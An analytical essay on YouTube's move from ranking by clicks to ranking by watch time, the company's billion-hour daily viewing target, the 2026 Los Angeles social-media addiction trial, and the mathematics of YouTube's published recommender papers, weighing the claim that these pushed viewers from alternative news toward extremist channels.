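# YouTube's billion-hour watch-time target, high-volume channels and the audiences of alternative news

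## The claim, step by step, and the terms needed to judge it

YouTube is Google's video-sharing site. Anyone can open a channel and publish videos, and software chooses which of the site's billions of videos to show each viewer. In 2012 YouTube began ranking videos by how long people watch them, and it set a goal of one billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. It reached that goal in October 2016. Critics have since argued that the pursuit of watch time rewarded channels that publish a great deal, including channels of political talk and alternative news, and that the site's recommendations then led those channels' viewers to extremists.

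The most famous version of the second half of that argument came from the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci. In a radio interview, WAMC's *How YouTube Is Changing Our Viewing Habits* (2017), she described watching Donald Trump's rallies and then getting recommendations for white supremacist conspiracy theories. Whatever she watched, she said, YouTube would push "a more hardcore version" of it. A year later, in an essay for The New York Times, she called the site a great radicalizer and wrote that its recommendation system "may be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st ...". *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* summarizes her essay as describing the same pattern on the left, where videos of Bernie Sanders led to suggestions that the US government was behind the September 11 attacks. Morris (2018), in *How YouTube Pushes Viewers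 Towards Extremism*, relates her explanation that YouTube depends on advertising, and therefore on attention, and that its software had in effect learned that viewers are attracted to more extreme content than they first chose.

Morris rightly calls her trial unscientific, since she noted only what YouTube offered her. It could not show what other viewers watched, let alone what they came to believe. YouTube denies that its recommendations steer people to extremes.

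### How a viewer comes to a video

The *recommender* is the software that chooses which videos to show on the home page, beside a video and after it. The home page mixes personal recommendations with news and videos from the viewer's subscriptions. The Up Next panel, beside a playing video, suggests what to watch afterwards. If autoplay is on, the player starts a related video when the current one ends. According to YouTube's *Auto-play videos*, autoplay on a phone stops after the viewer has been idle for 30 minutes on a mobile network or four hours on Wi-Fi. Short vertical videos have their own personalized feed, called Shorts.

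YouTube chooses videos for the home page based mainly on watch history, and for Up Next based mainly on the video now playing. In both cases the recommender compares a viewer's habits with those of similar viewers. If people who like certain tennis videos also enjoy jazz, for example, it may recommend jazz to a tennis fan. The software can do this without representing how extreme a video is, so a talk show and a white nationalist's channel can appear side by side simply because they share an audience.

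Viewers also reach videos without the recommender. They search for them, follow links from other websites, or open the Subscriptions feed, where YouTube lists new videos from the channels they subscribe to. In these cases the viewer or another website has already picked out the video or the channel. But subscriptions also feed the recommender, so subscribing to a channel brings more of its videos to the home page. YouTube's traffic report for channel owners also mixes the two kinds of traffic. It groups the home page and the Subscriptions feed under "browse features", while "suggested videos" covers both Up Next and links that creators write into their video descriptions. Views listed under "suggested videos" therefore do not always come from the recommender.

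YouTube says recommendations account for more viewing than subscriptions or search do. The company has put the share from recommendations at 70 percent of all viewing time, according to Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*. This figure measures how people reached videos and doesn't show what they would have watched without recommendations.

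### How channels earn

YouTube pays the more than 3 million channels in its Partner Program 55 percent of net revenue from advertisements on their ordinary videos and 45 percent of the revenue it allocates to them for Shorts. They also keep 70 percent of what viewers pay directly through channel memberships or Super Chat. To join, a channel needs 1,000 subscribers plus either 10 million Shorts views in 90 days or 4,000 hours of public viewing in a year, and YouTube counts recordings of public livestreams towards those hours. In February 2027, YouTube will double the hours requirement to 8,000 for new applicants. YouTube may also run advertisements on channels outside the program, but it pays those channels nothing.

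These terms are current and do not date from 2012 to 2016, but they show how a payment scheme can reward length independently of the recommender. A show with three-hour episodes reaches 4,000 hours after about 1,300 complete viewings, while a channel of five-minute videos needs 48,000. Under YouTube's *Manage mid-roll ad breaks in long videos*, only videos of eight minutes or more can carry advertisements in the middle. A talk channel might therefore lengthen its episodes because of the advertising rules, and an observer might mistakenly attribute the extra length to the ranking.

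### Six premises

Written out in full, the critics' argument has six premises:

1. YouTube made watch time its goal and trained its recommender on it.
2. This favoured high-volume channels.
3. Alternative news channels were among the gainers.
4. Recommendations led from those channels to extreme ones.
5. The recommender, and not the viewers' own choice, caused viewers to make that move.
6. The viewing changed what people believed.

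*Watch time* is the total time people spend watching videos, whether for one video, a channel or the whole site. A *ranking objective* is the quantity that engineers train the recommender to predict or raise. Premise 1 links the ranking objective to the billion-hour target, which was a goal for the company and could also be pursued with faster apps or better television software. A company can aim for more hours of watch time and still train its recommender on something else, or on several things at once.

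Even if the recommender was optimised for watch time, it might not have favoured *high-volume channels*, meaning those that publish many hours of video through frequent uploads, long videos or both. A recommender that selects the video most likely to keep a given viewer watching might pick a documentary from a channel that publishes twice a year. And if publishing more hours did lead to more recommendations, the main beneficiaries could have been video-game streamers, children's channels or television networks, which can produce many hours of video more easily than a lone political commentator can.

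If alternative news channels did gain, their viewers might then have received recommendations for more of the same, or for music. If the recommendations did point to extreme channels, viewers might have ignored them, or only people already looking for such channels might have clicked. People can also watch a lot of something without believing it.

The probabilities of the premises multiply, so someone who gives each of the six an 80 percent chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give the whole argument about a 26 percent chance.

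Later premises can still hold if an early one fails, though. A recommender designed to maximize clicks could also lead people to extremists, and it could do so from cooking videos as well as talk shows. Tufekci's argument depends on the commercial motive and premises 4 to 6, but not on high-volume channels. Evidence against premise 2 would therefore weaken the story about the billion-hour target but leave most of her essay unaffected.

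### Alternative, extreme and borderline

An *alternative news channel* offers news or political commentary as an alternative to established media. It can have any political leaning. An *extreme channel* is one that a given study classifies as extremist, white nationalist or similar, and studies differ on which channels qualify.

Chen and colleagues define alternative channels more narrowly, as ones that discuss controversial topics in a way that "attempts to legitimize discredited views by casting them as marginalized viewpoints". They compiled 322 such channels from three earlier lists, and Joe Rogan's is the most prominent. Their 290 extremist channels come from researchers' and watchdogs' lists of white supremacist, "alt-right" and hateful channels, and include that of the former Ku Klux Klan leader David Duke. Both lists lean heavily to the American right. A left-wing channel that attacks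 the established press would be alternative in the broad sense but would probably fall into their residual category, "other".

One of their sources for the alternative list was the Alternative Influence Network, a set of channels mapped by the researcher Rebecca Lewis. According to *Systematic review*, a survey of research on YouTube's recommendations, the network ranges from white nationalists to self-described conservatives and libertarians. Researchers who treat it as one category can measure its audience, but they cannot see viewers move from its mild end to its extreme end, which is the shift in premise 4.

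*Borderline content* is YouTube's term for videos that come close to breaking its rules without doing so, such as those claiming that the moon landing was faked or that orange juice cures cancer. Plenty of it is not political, and a white nationalist who speaks carefully may avoid the label. The figures YouTube has reported on borderline viewing since it changed its recommendations in 2019 therefore do not directly measure viewing of extreme channels.

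### Exposure and amplification

Exposure is the easier idea. It means that a person saw a video, or at least had it on the screen. A video can appear in the Up Next panel without being played. Researchers often study the panel with a *sock puppet*, an automated browser or account that imitates a viewer, and record the recommendations it receives. This can show what YouTube would offer someone with a certain viewing history, but not what that person would choose to watch, because the researchers program the clicks.

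*Amplification* here means the viewing that a recommender adds beyond what the same people would have watched under a stated alternative. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Amplification and Its Discontents*, the legal scholar Daphne Keller applies the word to any platform feature that increases exposure beyond what basic hosting provides, which would include nearly everything on the home page. In *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022) found three meanings in use: more reach than under some other design, reach of any kind, and showing users things they did not ask for. Only the first can be used to measure how much the recommender contributed, and it requires a baseline.

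An obvious baseline is a feed that shows the newest videos first. Researchers could make a similar comparison on Twitter, which kept 1 percent of its users on a chronological timeline after it introduced ranking. Stray and colleagues consider a chronological feed of every new item on YouTube useless, and they observe that chronological order rewards accounts that post more often. This complicates premise 2, because a recommender might reduce the advantage of high-volume channels compared with a chronological feed, even if it gives them more viewers than some other ranking method would.

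Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, use a baseline made of the viewer's own tastes. Let $m_{ij}$ be the value of video $j$ to viewer $i$, and let $C$ be the whole catalogue. If the viewer picked from the catalogue at random, with chances proportional to value, the share of topic $q$ in their viewing would be

$$r_{iq} = \frac{\sum_{j \in q} m_{ij}}{\sum_{j \in C} m_{ij}}.$$

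The recommender amplifies a topic for that viewer if the topic's actual share is higher than $r_{iq}$, and deamplifies it if the share is lower. For example, if $r_{iq}$ is 25 percent and the actual share is 50 percent, the recommender amplifies the topic. This definition is useful because it separates the recommender's contribution from the viewer's own preferences, as premise 5 requires. But nobody can browse the whole of YouTube, and the formula takes preferences as given. If last year's recommendations created this year's preferences, their effect is counted as part of the viewer's own preferences.

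A *rabbit hole* is a path on which successive recommendations take a viewer to more extreme material than the viewer started with or sought. A single odd suggestion therefore does not qualify, and neither does a search for an extremist by name. Chen and colleagues rightly criticize earlier fears about rabbit holes for relying on anecdotes and lacking a precise definition.

### Viewing and belief

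A browser extension can log what people watch, but finding out what they believe requires asking them, preferably before and after they watch. People watch extremists out of curiosity, to argue with them or to laugh at them, and some already agreed with them before watching. Personal accounts, such as Caleb Cain's description of being drawn into far-right YouTube, cover both the viewing and the change of mind, but a viewing log records only the viewing.

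### An invented viewer

Dana is an imaginary viewer who subscribes to a daily political talk show. In March the host interviews a white nationalist for an hour. In April Dana watches six hours of videos on the guest's channel.

Whether Dana moved from alternative to extreme depends first on how the channels are labelled. If a researcher classes the talk show as extreme because of the guests it invites, Dana was watching an extreme channel all along. If the researcher classes the show as alternative and the guest's channel as extreme, Dana moved in April. With those labels, a study that sorts videos by channel will count the March interview as alternative, although Dana spent that hour listening to a white nationalist.

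Dana may have reached the guest's channel by typing the guest's name into the search box, clicking a link in the interview's description, or following a suggestion in Up Next. A click on the description link would also be listed under "suggested videos" in YouTube's report. Playing the same interview with a sock puppet could confirm that YouTube suggested the channel, but not that a person like Dana would follow the suggestion.

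Suppose Up Next led Dana to the guest's channel, so that all six hours began with a recommendation. If Dana would otherwise have searched for the guest and watched four hours, only two of the six count as amplification. The amount also depends on when the comparison starts. Suppose Dana had discovered the talk show through the home page a year earlier and would never have heard of it otherwise. Compared with a YouTube that had no recommender for that whole year, all six hours might count as amplification, even if Dana found the guest's channel by searching.

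None of this shows what Dana believes. Suppose a pollster had interviewed Dana in February, at the end of March and in May, and Dana's views on race had hardened by the second interview and did not change after that. The change would have come before Dana first visited the guest's channel, so the likelier cause would be the talk show, where a host Dana trusted gave the guest an hour of airtime.

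## The billion-hour target and the switch from views to watch time

Premise 1, that YouTube made watch time its goal and trained its recommender on it, is the best documented of the six. Much of the evidence comes from YouTube executives, who for years were proud of the change and glad to explain it. YouTube began ranking by watch time in March 2012, some months before it set the billion-hour target, so the target cannot have been the original reason for the change.

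### What ranking by views rewarded

Cristos Goodrow, an engineer who had worked on Google's product search, took charge of YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011. At the time, the team cared about views above all. Its engineers trained the recommender to maximize clicks, and the number of views rose sharply.

In Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015), Goodrow explained that the problem was viewers hopping from video to video without finishing them. Someone looking for footage of a recent fight might click on a picture of a punch and find a man in his living room talking about the fight. They would then try another video, and perhaps another, and the software would count each click as a success.

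Uploaders learned to exploit this. YouTube still let people post a video as a response to someone else's, and it placed these responses near the top of the suggestions beside the original. Women who became known as "reply girls" uploaded short, rambling responses to popular videos, with thumbnails that showed their cleavage. Many viewers clicked and then pressed the dislike button, which the software counted as a sign of interest. Alejandra Gaitan, one of the best known, reportedly made about $100 from a typical video and nearly $1,000 from the most popular ones.

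### The change of March 2012

On March 15, 2012, YouTube made watch time, instead of views, the deciding factor in what to recommend. Daily views immediately fell by about 20 percent. Goodrow told Business Insider that he swung between pride and panic until he saw from the data that as many people were visiting as before and watching for longer. Some uploaders phoned him to say the site must be broken. One, who by Goodrow's account had quit his job to make misleading videos, said he would have to go back to work because he could no longer pay his mortgage.

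Business Insider also repeats a figure from the trade magazine Adweek that average watch time rose from one minute to four in the year to May 2012. If that means minutes per view, it is hard to reconcile with YouTube's own totals. The company reported 4 billion views a day in 2012 and, that August, 4 billion hours a month, or about two minutes per view. A rise in average watch time is plausible, but it probably wasn't fourfold across the whole site.

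YouTube explained the new ranking to creators in August 2012, in a post called *Why We Focus on Watch Time*. The company wrote that the old system had rewarded videos that attracted clicks, such as those with "cleavage thumbnails", over videos that kept people watching. The new one favoured videos that increased the time a viewer spent on YouTube, "not only on the next view, but also successive views thereafter".

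The measure was therefore the length of a whole visit, so a short video could score well. One viewer might play a three-minute clip that leads to another forty minutes of watching, while another watches a twenty-minute lecture and then closes the browser. By YouTube's description, the recommender should value the clip more highly.

Creators were already trying to game the new system. Some shortened their videos so that more viewers would reach the end, and others padded them to collect more minutes. YouTube advised against both, since shortening a video would not make people more likely to see it, and lengthening it might not help either because a long video is harder to sit through. The company already listed search among the updated features, and in October 2012 it extended ranking by watch time to search results.

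The August post is about as direct as evidence for premise 1 could be. In it, YouTube told video creators what it was then optimising for, and it had little reason to mislead them.

### Time as a measure of satisfaction

YouTube justified the switch by arguing that watch time tracks what viewers want better than clicks do. Goodrow reasoned that if a viewer had to click many times, the clicks were weak evidence of how much value that viewer was getting, and that staying with a video was a better sign. The argument has considerable merit, because people click before they have seen a video, so a click mostly measures how attractive the title and thumbnail are. Once the video is playing, a viewer who feels cheated can leave, which limits the watch time. The results Goodrow reported from March 2012 fit the argument, since the number of visitors held steady and they watched for longer.

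But this shows only that watch time is better than clicks at weeding out videos that don't deliver what they promise. It's much less clear that watch time can rank two videos that both do. Susan Wojcicki, who became YouTube's chief executive in 2014, discussed the site in *How to find — and keep — true North*, an episode of the business podcast Masters of Scale. Her stock example of something video teaches better than text was how to tie a tie. A viewer who learns the knot from a one-minute clip and leaves is presumably happier than one who needs ten minutes for the same lesson, yet the ten-minute lesson earns more watch time. Counting the whole visit doesn't help much, because someone who has just learned to tie a tie may have no reason to keep watching.

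Shishir Mehrotra, who led the team that moved YouTube from clicks to hours, later conceded on the same podcast that the billion-hour goal had "an obvious flaw", which was that nobody had established that watching so much YouTube was good for people. A columnist at the trade publication MediaPost understood the appeal of a goal so clear and so closely tied to revenue, but objected that it "does not encourage responsibility". The computer scientist Francis Irving called the recommender "an addiction engine" in *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*, a 2019 Bloomberg investigation published in the Daily Herald, though he granted that it "works well for a lot of people". He said that when he raised his concerns with YouTube staff, they were incredulous or indicated that they had no incentive to change the software.

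YouTube also had a financial reason to prefer watch time. The longer people watch, the more advertisements it can show them, as the company noted in the August post. The satisfaction argument may still be right, but YouTube would have had reason to adopt watch time even if the measure tracked satisfaction badly, so the company's enthusiasm is weak evidence that it tracked satisfaction well. YouTube later added viewer surveys to its ranking, which suggests that its engineers had also found watch time insufficient.

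### Who set the target, and when

Google sets goals through a system called objectives and key results, or OKRs. A team writes down an objective and a few measurable results that would show it had been met. The investor John Doerr, who brought the system to Google, told YouTube's story in his 2018 book *Measure What Matters*, which includes Goodrow's and Wojcicki's own accounts.

*OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*, a critical blog post that retells Doerr's chapter, begins with an email that Goodrow sent to YouTube's leaders in September 2011. "All other things being equal, our goal is to increase [video] watch time", he wrote. YouTube, which then had about eight hundred employees, set hundreds of OKRs each quarter and completed fewer than half of them. Goodrow wanted fewer goals and a better measure. He won the argument after six months, helped by a recommendation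 engine that Jim McFadden, an engineer in Google's research group, was already building. Later in 2012, Mehrotra announced the billion-hour target at YouTube's annual leadership summit.

The Information, a technology news site, reports that Salar Kamangar, then YouTube's chief executive, and his lieutenants set the target in the autumn of 2012. That broadly fits Doerr's account, since Mehrotra was one of the company's leaders. Dinzeo (2026), in *YouTube executive pressed about 1-billion-hour watch time goal at Calif. trial*, dates the goal to 2013. Most likely, the leadership chose the goal in the autumn of 2012 and the four-year plan began in January 2013.

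The figure seems to owe more to ambition than to analysis. Shortform's *Marketing OKR Examples*, a summary of the same chapter, calls the goal "hugely aspirational". In a podcast interview with ICE, the exchange operator, Doerr said YouTube put a billion hours in context by comparing it with television. It would equal about 20 percent of television viewing worldwide. The Information gives the same comparison and reports that employees heard the target would matter more than any other measure, including revenue, and would guide every major decision.

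The blogger reproduces the objective from Doerr, with its numbers blanked out. It covers search, the main app, viewing on living-room televisions, video games and virtual reality, but does not mention news or politics. YouTube seems to have been thinking about devices and products, with the recommender as one of several ways to meet the objective.

The target and the recommender were nonetheless closely connected. Fortune (2019) reported that Google's divisions use company metrics to decide how to pay staff and build software such as the recommendation system. Paul Covington, a Google engineer who helped design the neural network that YouTube introduced in 2015, was asked at a conference how his team chose its goals. "Product tells us that we want to increase this metric," he replied, "and then we go and increase it."

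YouTube was already ranking videos by watch time when it chose the billion-hour target, and it would probably have gone on doing so without one. Bloomberg's investigation in the Daily Herald therefore oversimplifies when it describes YouTube as setting the target and rewriting its recommendation engine to reach it. The target gave everyone at the company a reason to push harder for watch time. Anyone who blames the target in particular has to identify something YouTube did between late 2012 and October 2016 that the March 2012 ranking would not have led to anyway. A former senior manager told Bloomberg, "We were so in the weeds trying to hit our goals", which suggests that the target took attention away from other problems, a different charge from having changed the ranking.

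Wojcicki inherited the goal in February 2014, when, as she recalled, YouTube was a third of the way there. "They thought it would break the internet!" she told Doerr, but she liked how clear the objective was and said it gave the technical staff "a North Star". YouTube reached a billion hours a day in October 2016, nearly three months before the deadline, and the public learned of it the following February.

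### The arithmetic of a tenfold rise

The Information describes the target as a tenfold increase from roughly 100 million hours a day. To reach it in four years, watch time would have to grow by about 78 percent a year ($10^{1/4} \approx 1.78$).

The starting point was probably higher than 100 million hours a day. YouTube's August 2012 figure of 4 billion hours a month comes to about 133 million a day. Watch time grew 7.5-fold from there to a billion hours a day in about fifty months, or some 62 percent a year. Perhaps YouTube measured its tenfold rise from the beginning of 2012, before the new ranking, or perhaps someone rounded 133 down to 100.

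The table sets the published figures against a steady climb of 78 percent a year from 100 million hours in January 2013.

| Date | Reported hours a day | Steady path | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2012 | 133 million | – | YouTube (4 billion a month) |
| February 2014 | about 333 million | 187 million | Daily Herald (Wojcicki's "a third") |
| December 2014 | more than 300 million | 301 million | Business Insider, from The New York Times |
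| July 2015 | more than 500 million | 422 million | Business Insider, from an unnamed source |
| October 2016 | 1 billion | 866 million | Daily Herald |

The two figures for 2014 conflict, since watch time is unlikely to have stayed flat for most of a year in which YouTube claimed rapid growth. The December number may have been out of date when it was published, and Wojcicki gave a rounded fraction from memory.

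YouTube told Business Insider in 2015 that watch time had been growing by 50 percent a year since 2012. At that rate, 133 million hours would have become only about 720 million by October 2016. The available figures don't establish whether growth sped up after YouTube introduced its neural network in 2015. If watch time was 500 million hours in July 2015, it grew by about 57 percent a year before that month and 74 percent a year after it. But the source gives the figure as *more than* 500 million, and if the true number was 550 million, growth was about 62 percent a year in both periods.

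### How much of the growth came from the recommender

The jump in viewing time in 2012 is the best evidence that ranking mattered. YouTube wrote that viewing time across the site rose "immediately" after the changes and kept rising as it adjusted its suggestions further. Phones and new uploads spread gradually, so an abrupt rise suggests that the ranking was responsible. But YouTube did not say how large the rise was, and an immediate gain from one change can't by itself explain four years of growth.

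Part of the growth in watch time came from a larger audience. YouTube said in 2013 that it had passed 1 billion monthly users. By early 2017, about 2 billion people watched at least one video every 90 days, according to a former manager whom Crosswalk cites in an excerpt from a MediaPost article. If the audience doubled while watch time rose 7.5-fold, the average person was watching nearly four times as much. This estimate is rough because a 90-day count includes occasional visitors whom a monthly count misses, so the audience may have grown less than this and viewing per person more.

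The recommender is one of several things that could have made people watch more. Google's Android software, which ran 88 percent of smartphones, came with the YouTube app installed. Google, which handled about 93 percent of internet searches, also embedded YouTube videos in its search results. YouTube had a company-wide initiative to boost viewing on phones and another to boost subscriptions. Autoplay removed the need to click on the next video, and it may have added hours that nobody was really watching.

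The supply of videos was growing too. Neal Mohan, YouTube's product chief, credited both the recommender and the ever-richer collection of videos (Solomon, 2017, *YouTube Could Be About to Overtake TV as America's Most Watched Platform*). People were uploading 400 hours of video every minute, or about 65 years of footage a day.

These causes can't be split into separate shares of the growth, because each affects the others. A better recommender helps more when there are more videos to choose from, and a large catalogue helps more when viewers can find what they want in it. Autoplay needs software to pick the next video, so the hours it adds also depend on the recommender. From the public figures, I think the recommender contributed a large part of the growth, but they don't support any particular percentage. To support one, YouTube would have to publish a comparison with similar viewers it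 had left on the old ranking.

Solomon's headline also overstates what YouTube had achieved. YouTube's billion hours a day were watched worldwide, while Americans alone watched about 1.25 billion hours of television a day. A fairer comparison is with other online video services. In January 2016 Facebook reported 100 million hours a day and Netflix 116 million.

### The Los Angeles trial

Goodrow had to defend the target again in February 2026, this time before a jury. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old Californian whom the court identified as K.G.M. or Kaley, had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. She sued YouTube, Meta (which owns Instagram), TikTok and Snapchat, but the last two settled before the trial. The case was a bellwether, a test case meant to guide the handling of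 thousands of similar claims.

The trial concerned compulsive use by young people, not political content, so the jury did not have to decide whether YouTube favoured alternative news channels or led anyone to extremists. The plaintiff's lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay rather than the content of videos because Section 230, a provision of American law, shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

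In his opening statement, the plaintiff's attorney, Mark Lanier, cited internal Google documents that compared some of the company's products to a casino (Fortune, 2026). YouTube's attorney, Luis Li, answered that Kaley had testified she was not addicted to YouTube, and that about 10,000 pages of medical records contained no example of such an addiction. He also told jurors that she had used YouTube for an average of 29 minutes a day over the previous five years, according to Bloomberg Law's *YouTube Lawyer Sees No Addiction From Half Hour of Videos* (2026). That is close to what the average user watched when YouTube reached its target, if a billion hours are divided among 2 billion people. Those five years began when Kaley was about fifteen, so her average leaves out most of the childhood that the case was about.

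Goodrow took the stand on February 23. Lanier questioned him about the billion-hour target, which YouTube had called its "big, hairy, audacious goal," and showed him company documents in which engagement was a priority. Other internal papers referred to outside research on the harm of watching too much video. ABA Journal's *On witness stand, YouTube VP says his kids watch 5 to 6* adds that Lanier produced documents in which the company discussed the platform's addictive features. Lanier also pointed out that Goodrow's pay rose with the company's share price.

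Goodrow replied in testimony that "YouTube is not designed to maximise time," according to The Star's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction*. He said it was designed to give people the most value and that YouTube did not want anyone to be addicted to anything. Endless scrolling, he said, would mean the recommender was failing to find viewers something to watch. *YouTube VP Says 5-6 Hours Daily 'Very Good' For His Kids* (Clough, 2026) reports that Goodrow also testified that he let his children watch for five or six hours a day, which he considered "very good" for them.

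Goodrow's denial may be a fair account of YouTube in 2026, but it is difficult to accept for the years of the target. In August 2012 YouTube told creators that it was "optimizing for how a video contributes to a longer viewing session". Goodrow had argued since 2011 that watch time was only a stand-in for value, but a recommender trained on watch time optimizes for it regardless of what its designers hope it represents.

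The jury found on March 25 that negligence by both companies was a substantial factor in harming Kaley. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and assigned 30 percent of the responsibility to YouTube. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, so YouTube's share of the total was about $1.8 million. A Google spokesperson told Good Morning America that the case misunderstood YouTube, which was "a responsibly built streaming platform, not a social media site".

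Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied YouTube and Meta a new trial in early June. YouTube filed its notice of appeal on July 13, a few days after Meta, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), and the appeal still appears to be pending in early December. In the meantime, YouTube has settled another of the Los Angeles test cases on confidential terms, a month before trial, as reported in Patton's *YouTube Settles Bellwether Social Media Harm Suit Ahead of California Trial* (2026). In November, a California appeals court ruled for the companies, declining to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

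## How a recommender trained on watch time chooses videos, and whether that favours extremes

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, by the Google engineers Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016), is the best public account of the recommender during the years of the billion-hour target. It came out in September 2016, a month before YouTube reached the target. The final ranking step it describes predicts watch time, although Goodrow told the Los Angeles jury that YouTube is not designed to maximise time. The paper never discusses politics or misinformation, but it gives enough of the arithmetic to work out by hand which videos the ranking favours.

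### From millions of videos to a few hundred

The recommender works in two stages because YouTube has only tens of milliseconds to respond, which is too little time to examine the whole catalogue closely. A neural network for *candidate generation* cuts millions of videos down to a few hundred, and a second network for *ranking* then scores those in more detail.

Candidate generation starts from the viewer's history. In the experiments that Covington and colleagues report, the network turned each of up to 50 recently watched videos into a list of 256 numbers, called an embedding, and averaged the lists. It treated recent searches the same way, then added the viewer's region, device, age and gender. From all this it computed one embedding $u$ for the viewer. Each video $j$ in the catalogue $V$ also has an embedding, $v_j$, and the predicted probability that the viewer watches video $i$ next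 is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{v_i \cdot u}}{\sum_{j \in V} e^{v_j \cdot u}}.$$

Training adjusts the embeddings until the network assigns high probabilities to videos that people with similar histories went on to watch. This requires no information about what any of the videos are about.

The engineers trained the network on every YouTube view they had logged, including views of videos embedded on other websites, so that a video people discovered elsewhere could quickly spread through recommendations. A video that took off on a political forum could presumably enter the system this way. The engineers also took the same number of training examples from each user, to stop a small group of very active viewers from dominating. At this stage, someone who watched conspiracy videos all night therefore had no more influence on the network than someone who watched a few songs.

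The engineers also got better results in live tests when they trained the network to predict a viewer's next video than when they trained it to guess a randomly hidden video from the viewer's history. They attributed this to the order in which people watch. Viewers follow a series from the beginning, and they often discover a musical genre through its most popular artists before moving to smaller niches. A network trained on next watches reproduces these sequences. If enough viewers had already drifted from talk shows to white nationalists on their own, it could have reproduced that sequence too, and suggested the next step to people who would not otherwise have taken it.

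A network trained on several weeks of data would predict a video's average popularity over those weeks, and so would underrate new videos. The engineers therefore added an input called "example age", which measures how long before the end of the training period a viewing took place. The system sets this input to zero when it makes recommendations, so that its predictions apply to the present. In the paper's chart for one video, the predictions closely follow its actual burst of popularity, whereas a network without the input would have predicted nearly constant popularity. The engineers found that viewers consistently preferred fresh videos, "though not at the expense of relevance". This preference is one reason to expect channels to benefit from uploading often.

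### Ranking by expected watch time

The ranking network uses hundreds of inputs. According to The Morning Paper's *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), a computer scientist's summary, the most important ones describe how the viewer has previously interacted with the video and similar ones. The network learns from impressions, the times YouTube showed someone a video's title and thumbnail. Most impressions did not lead to a click.

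An ordinary logistic regression would predict the probability of a click. The engineers changed it by giving each click a weight equal to the number of seconds the person then watched, while each impression without a click kept a weight of one. To see the effect, take $N$ impressions that look identical to the network, of which $k$ led to clicks, with watch times $T_1, \dots, T_k$. Training looks for the single value $p$ that maximises

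$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} T_i \log p + (N-k)\log(1-p).$$

Setting the derivative to zero and rearranging gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} T_i}{N-k}.$$

The left-hand side is the odds. Because of the weights, $p$ is no longer the chance of a click, but the odds are close to what the engineers wanted, the average watch time per impression, $\sum T_i / N$. The only difference is that the odds leave clicked impressions out of the denominator. If 5 percent of impressions lead to clicks, the odds are about 5 percent too high.

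Suppose YouTube shows a boxing match to 1,000 people, and 50 of them click and watch for an average of 600 seconds. The odds are 30,000 seconds watched divided by 950 impressions without a click, or 31.6, compared with a true average of 30 seconds per impression. A misleading video with a punch in its thumbnail, also shown to 1,000 people, gets 100 clicks but is watched for an average of only 60 seconds. Its odds are 6,000 / 900, or 6.7. The match therefore ranks higher, whereas a ranking by clicks would have put the misleading video first.

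The approximation gets worse when clicks are common. A video that half of viewers click and watch for 60 seconds has odds of 60, but it averages only 30 seconds per impression. It would rank above a video that 5 percent click and watch for 800 seconds, which has odds of 42 and averages 40 seconds per impression. The error raises the ranking of videos that a viewer is very likely to click, perhaps the latest from a favourite host. Covington and his co-authors considered clicks rare enough that the difference would not matter.

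The 2016 ranker predicts time spent on the recommended video itself, which is a narrower objective than the whole-session measure YouTube described to creators in 2012. In its training data, a three-minute clip that leads to another forty minutes of watching counts for three minutes. Longer sessions could still influence the system indirectly, because the engineers relied on live experiments to decide which version to keep, and these measured watch time among other things.

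### What YouTube built next

Later versions did give recommendations credit for what followed them. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions and receives numerical rewards, and training makes the actions that preceded high rewards more likely. Minmin Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, applied a method of this kind, REINFORCE, to YouTube and tested it in live experiments. The general objective, which *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) sets out for recommenders, is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximises

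$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward from recommendation $t$ in a sequence of $T$, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. With $\gamma$ at zero, only the immediate reward matters. As it approaches one, the three-minute clip gets credit for nearly all of the next forty minutes. Chen's team added up rewards over four to ten hours, which covers an evening's viewing but not a change of taste over months.

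A new recommender has to learn from records of what the old one chose to show, which can pass on the old one's biases. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation in which Chen's team demonstrated this with ten videos, whose rewards ran from 1 to 10. The old recommender showed the worst video 18 percent of the time and the best one less than 2 percent. Without a correction, the new recommender settled mostly on the middling videos. It found the best video when the team gave more weight to choices that it would make more often than the old one did. An uncorrected recommender could likewise have kept favouring whatever its predecessor had shown too often, including political videos.

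YouTube shows several recommendations at once, which creates another difficulty because there are about 60 billion billion ways to choose and order ten videos out of a hundred, too many to evaluate separately. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, including Covington and McFadden, 2019) breaks the value of a set into the values of its individual videos, each weighted by the chance that the viewer picks it.

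YouTube also moved away from a single objective. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes a ranker that makes several predictions about each video at once. Some concern engagement, such as clicks and watching, and others concern satisfaction, such as likes. The predictions share parts of one network, and a formula combines them into a score. The engineers also tried to correct for people clicking on a video partly because it is at the top of the list. Without this correction, a video that started near the top would collect clicks, look more relevant than it was and stay there.

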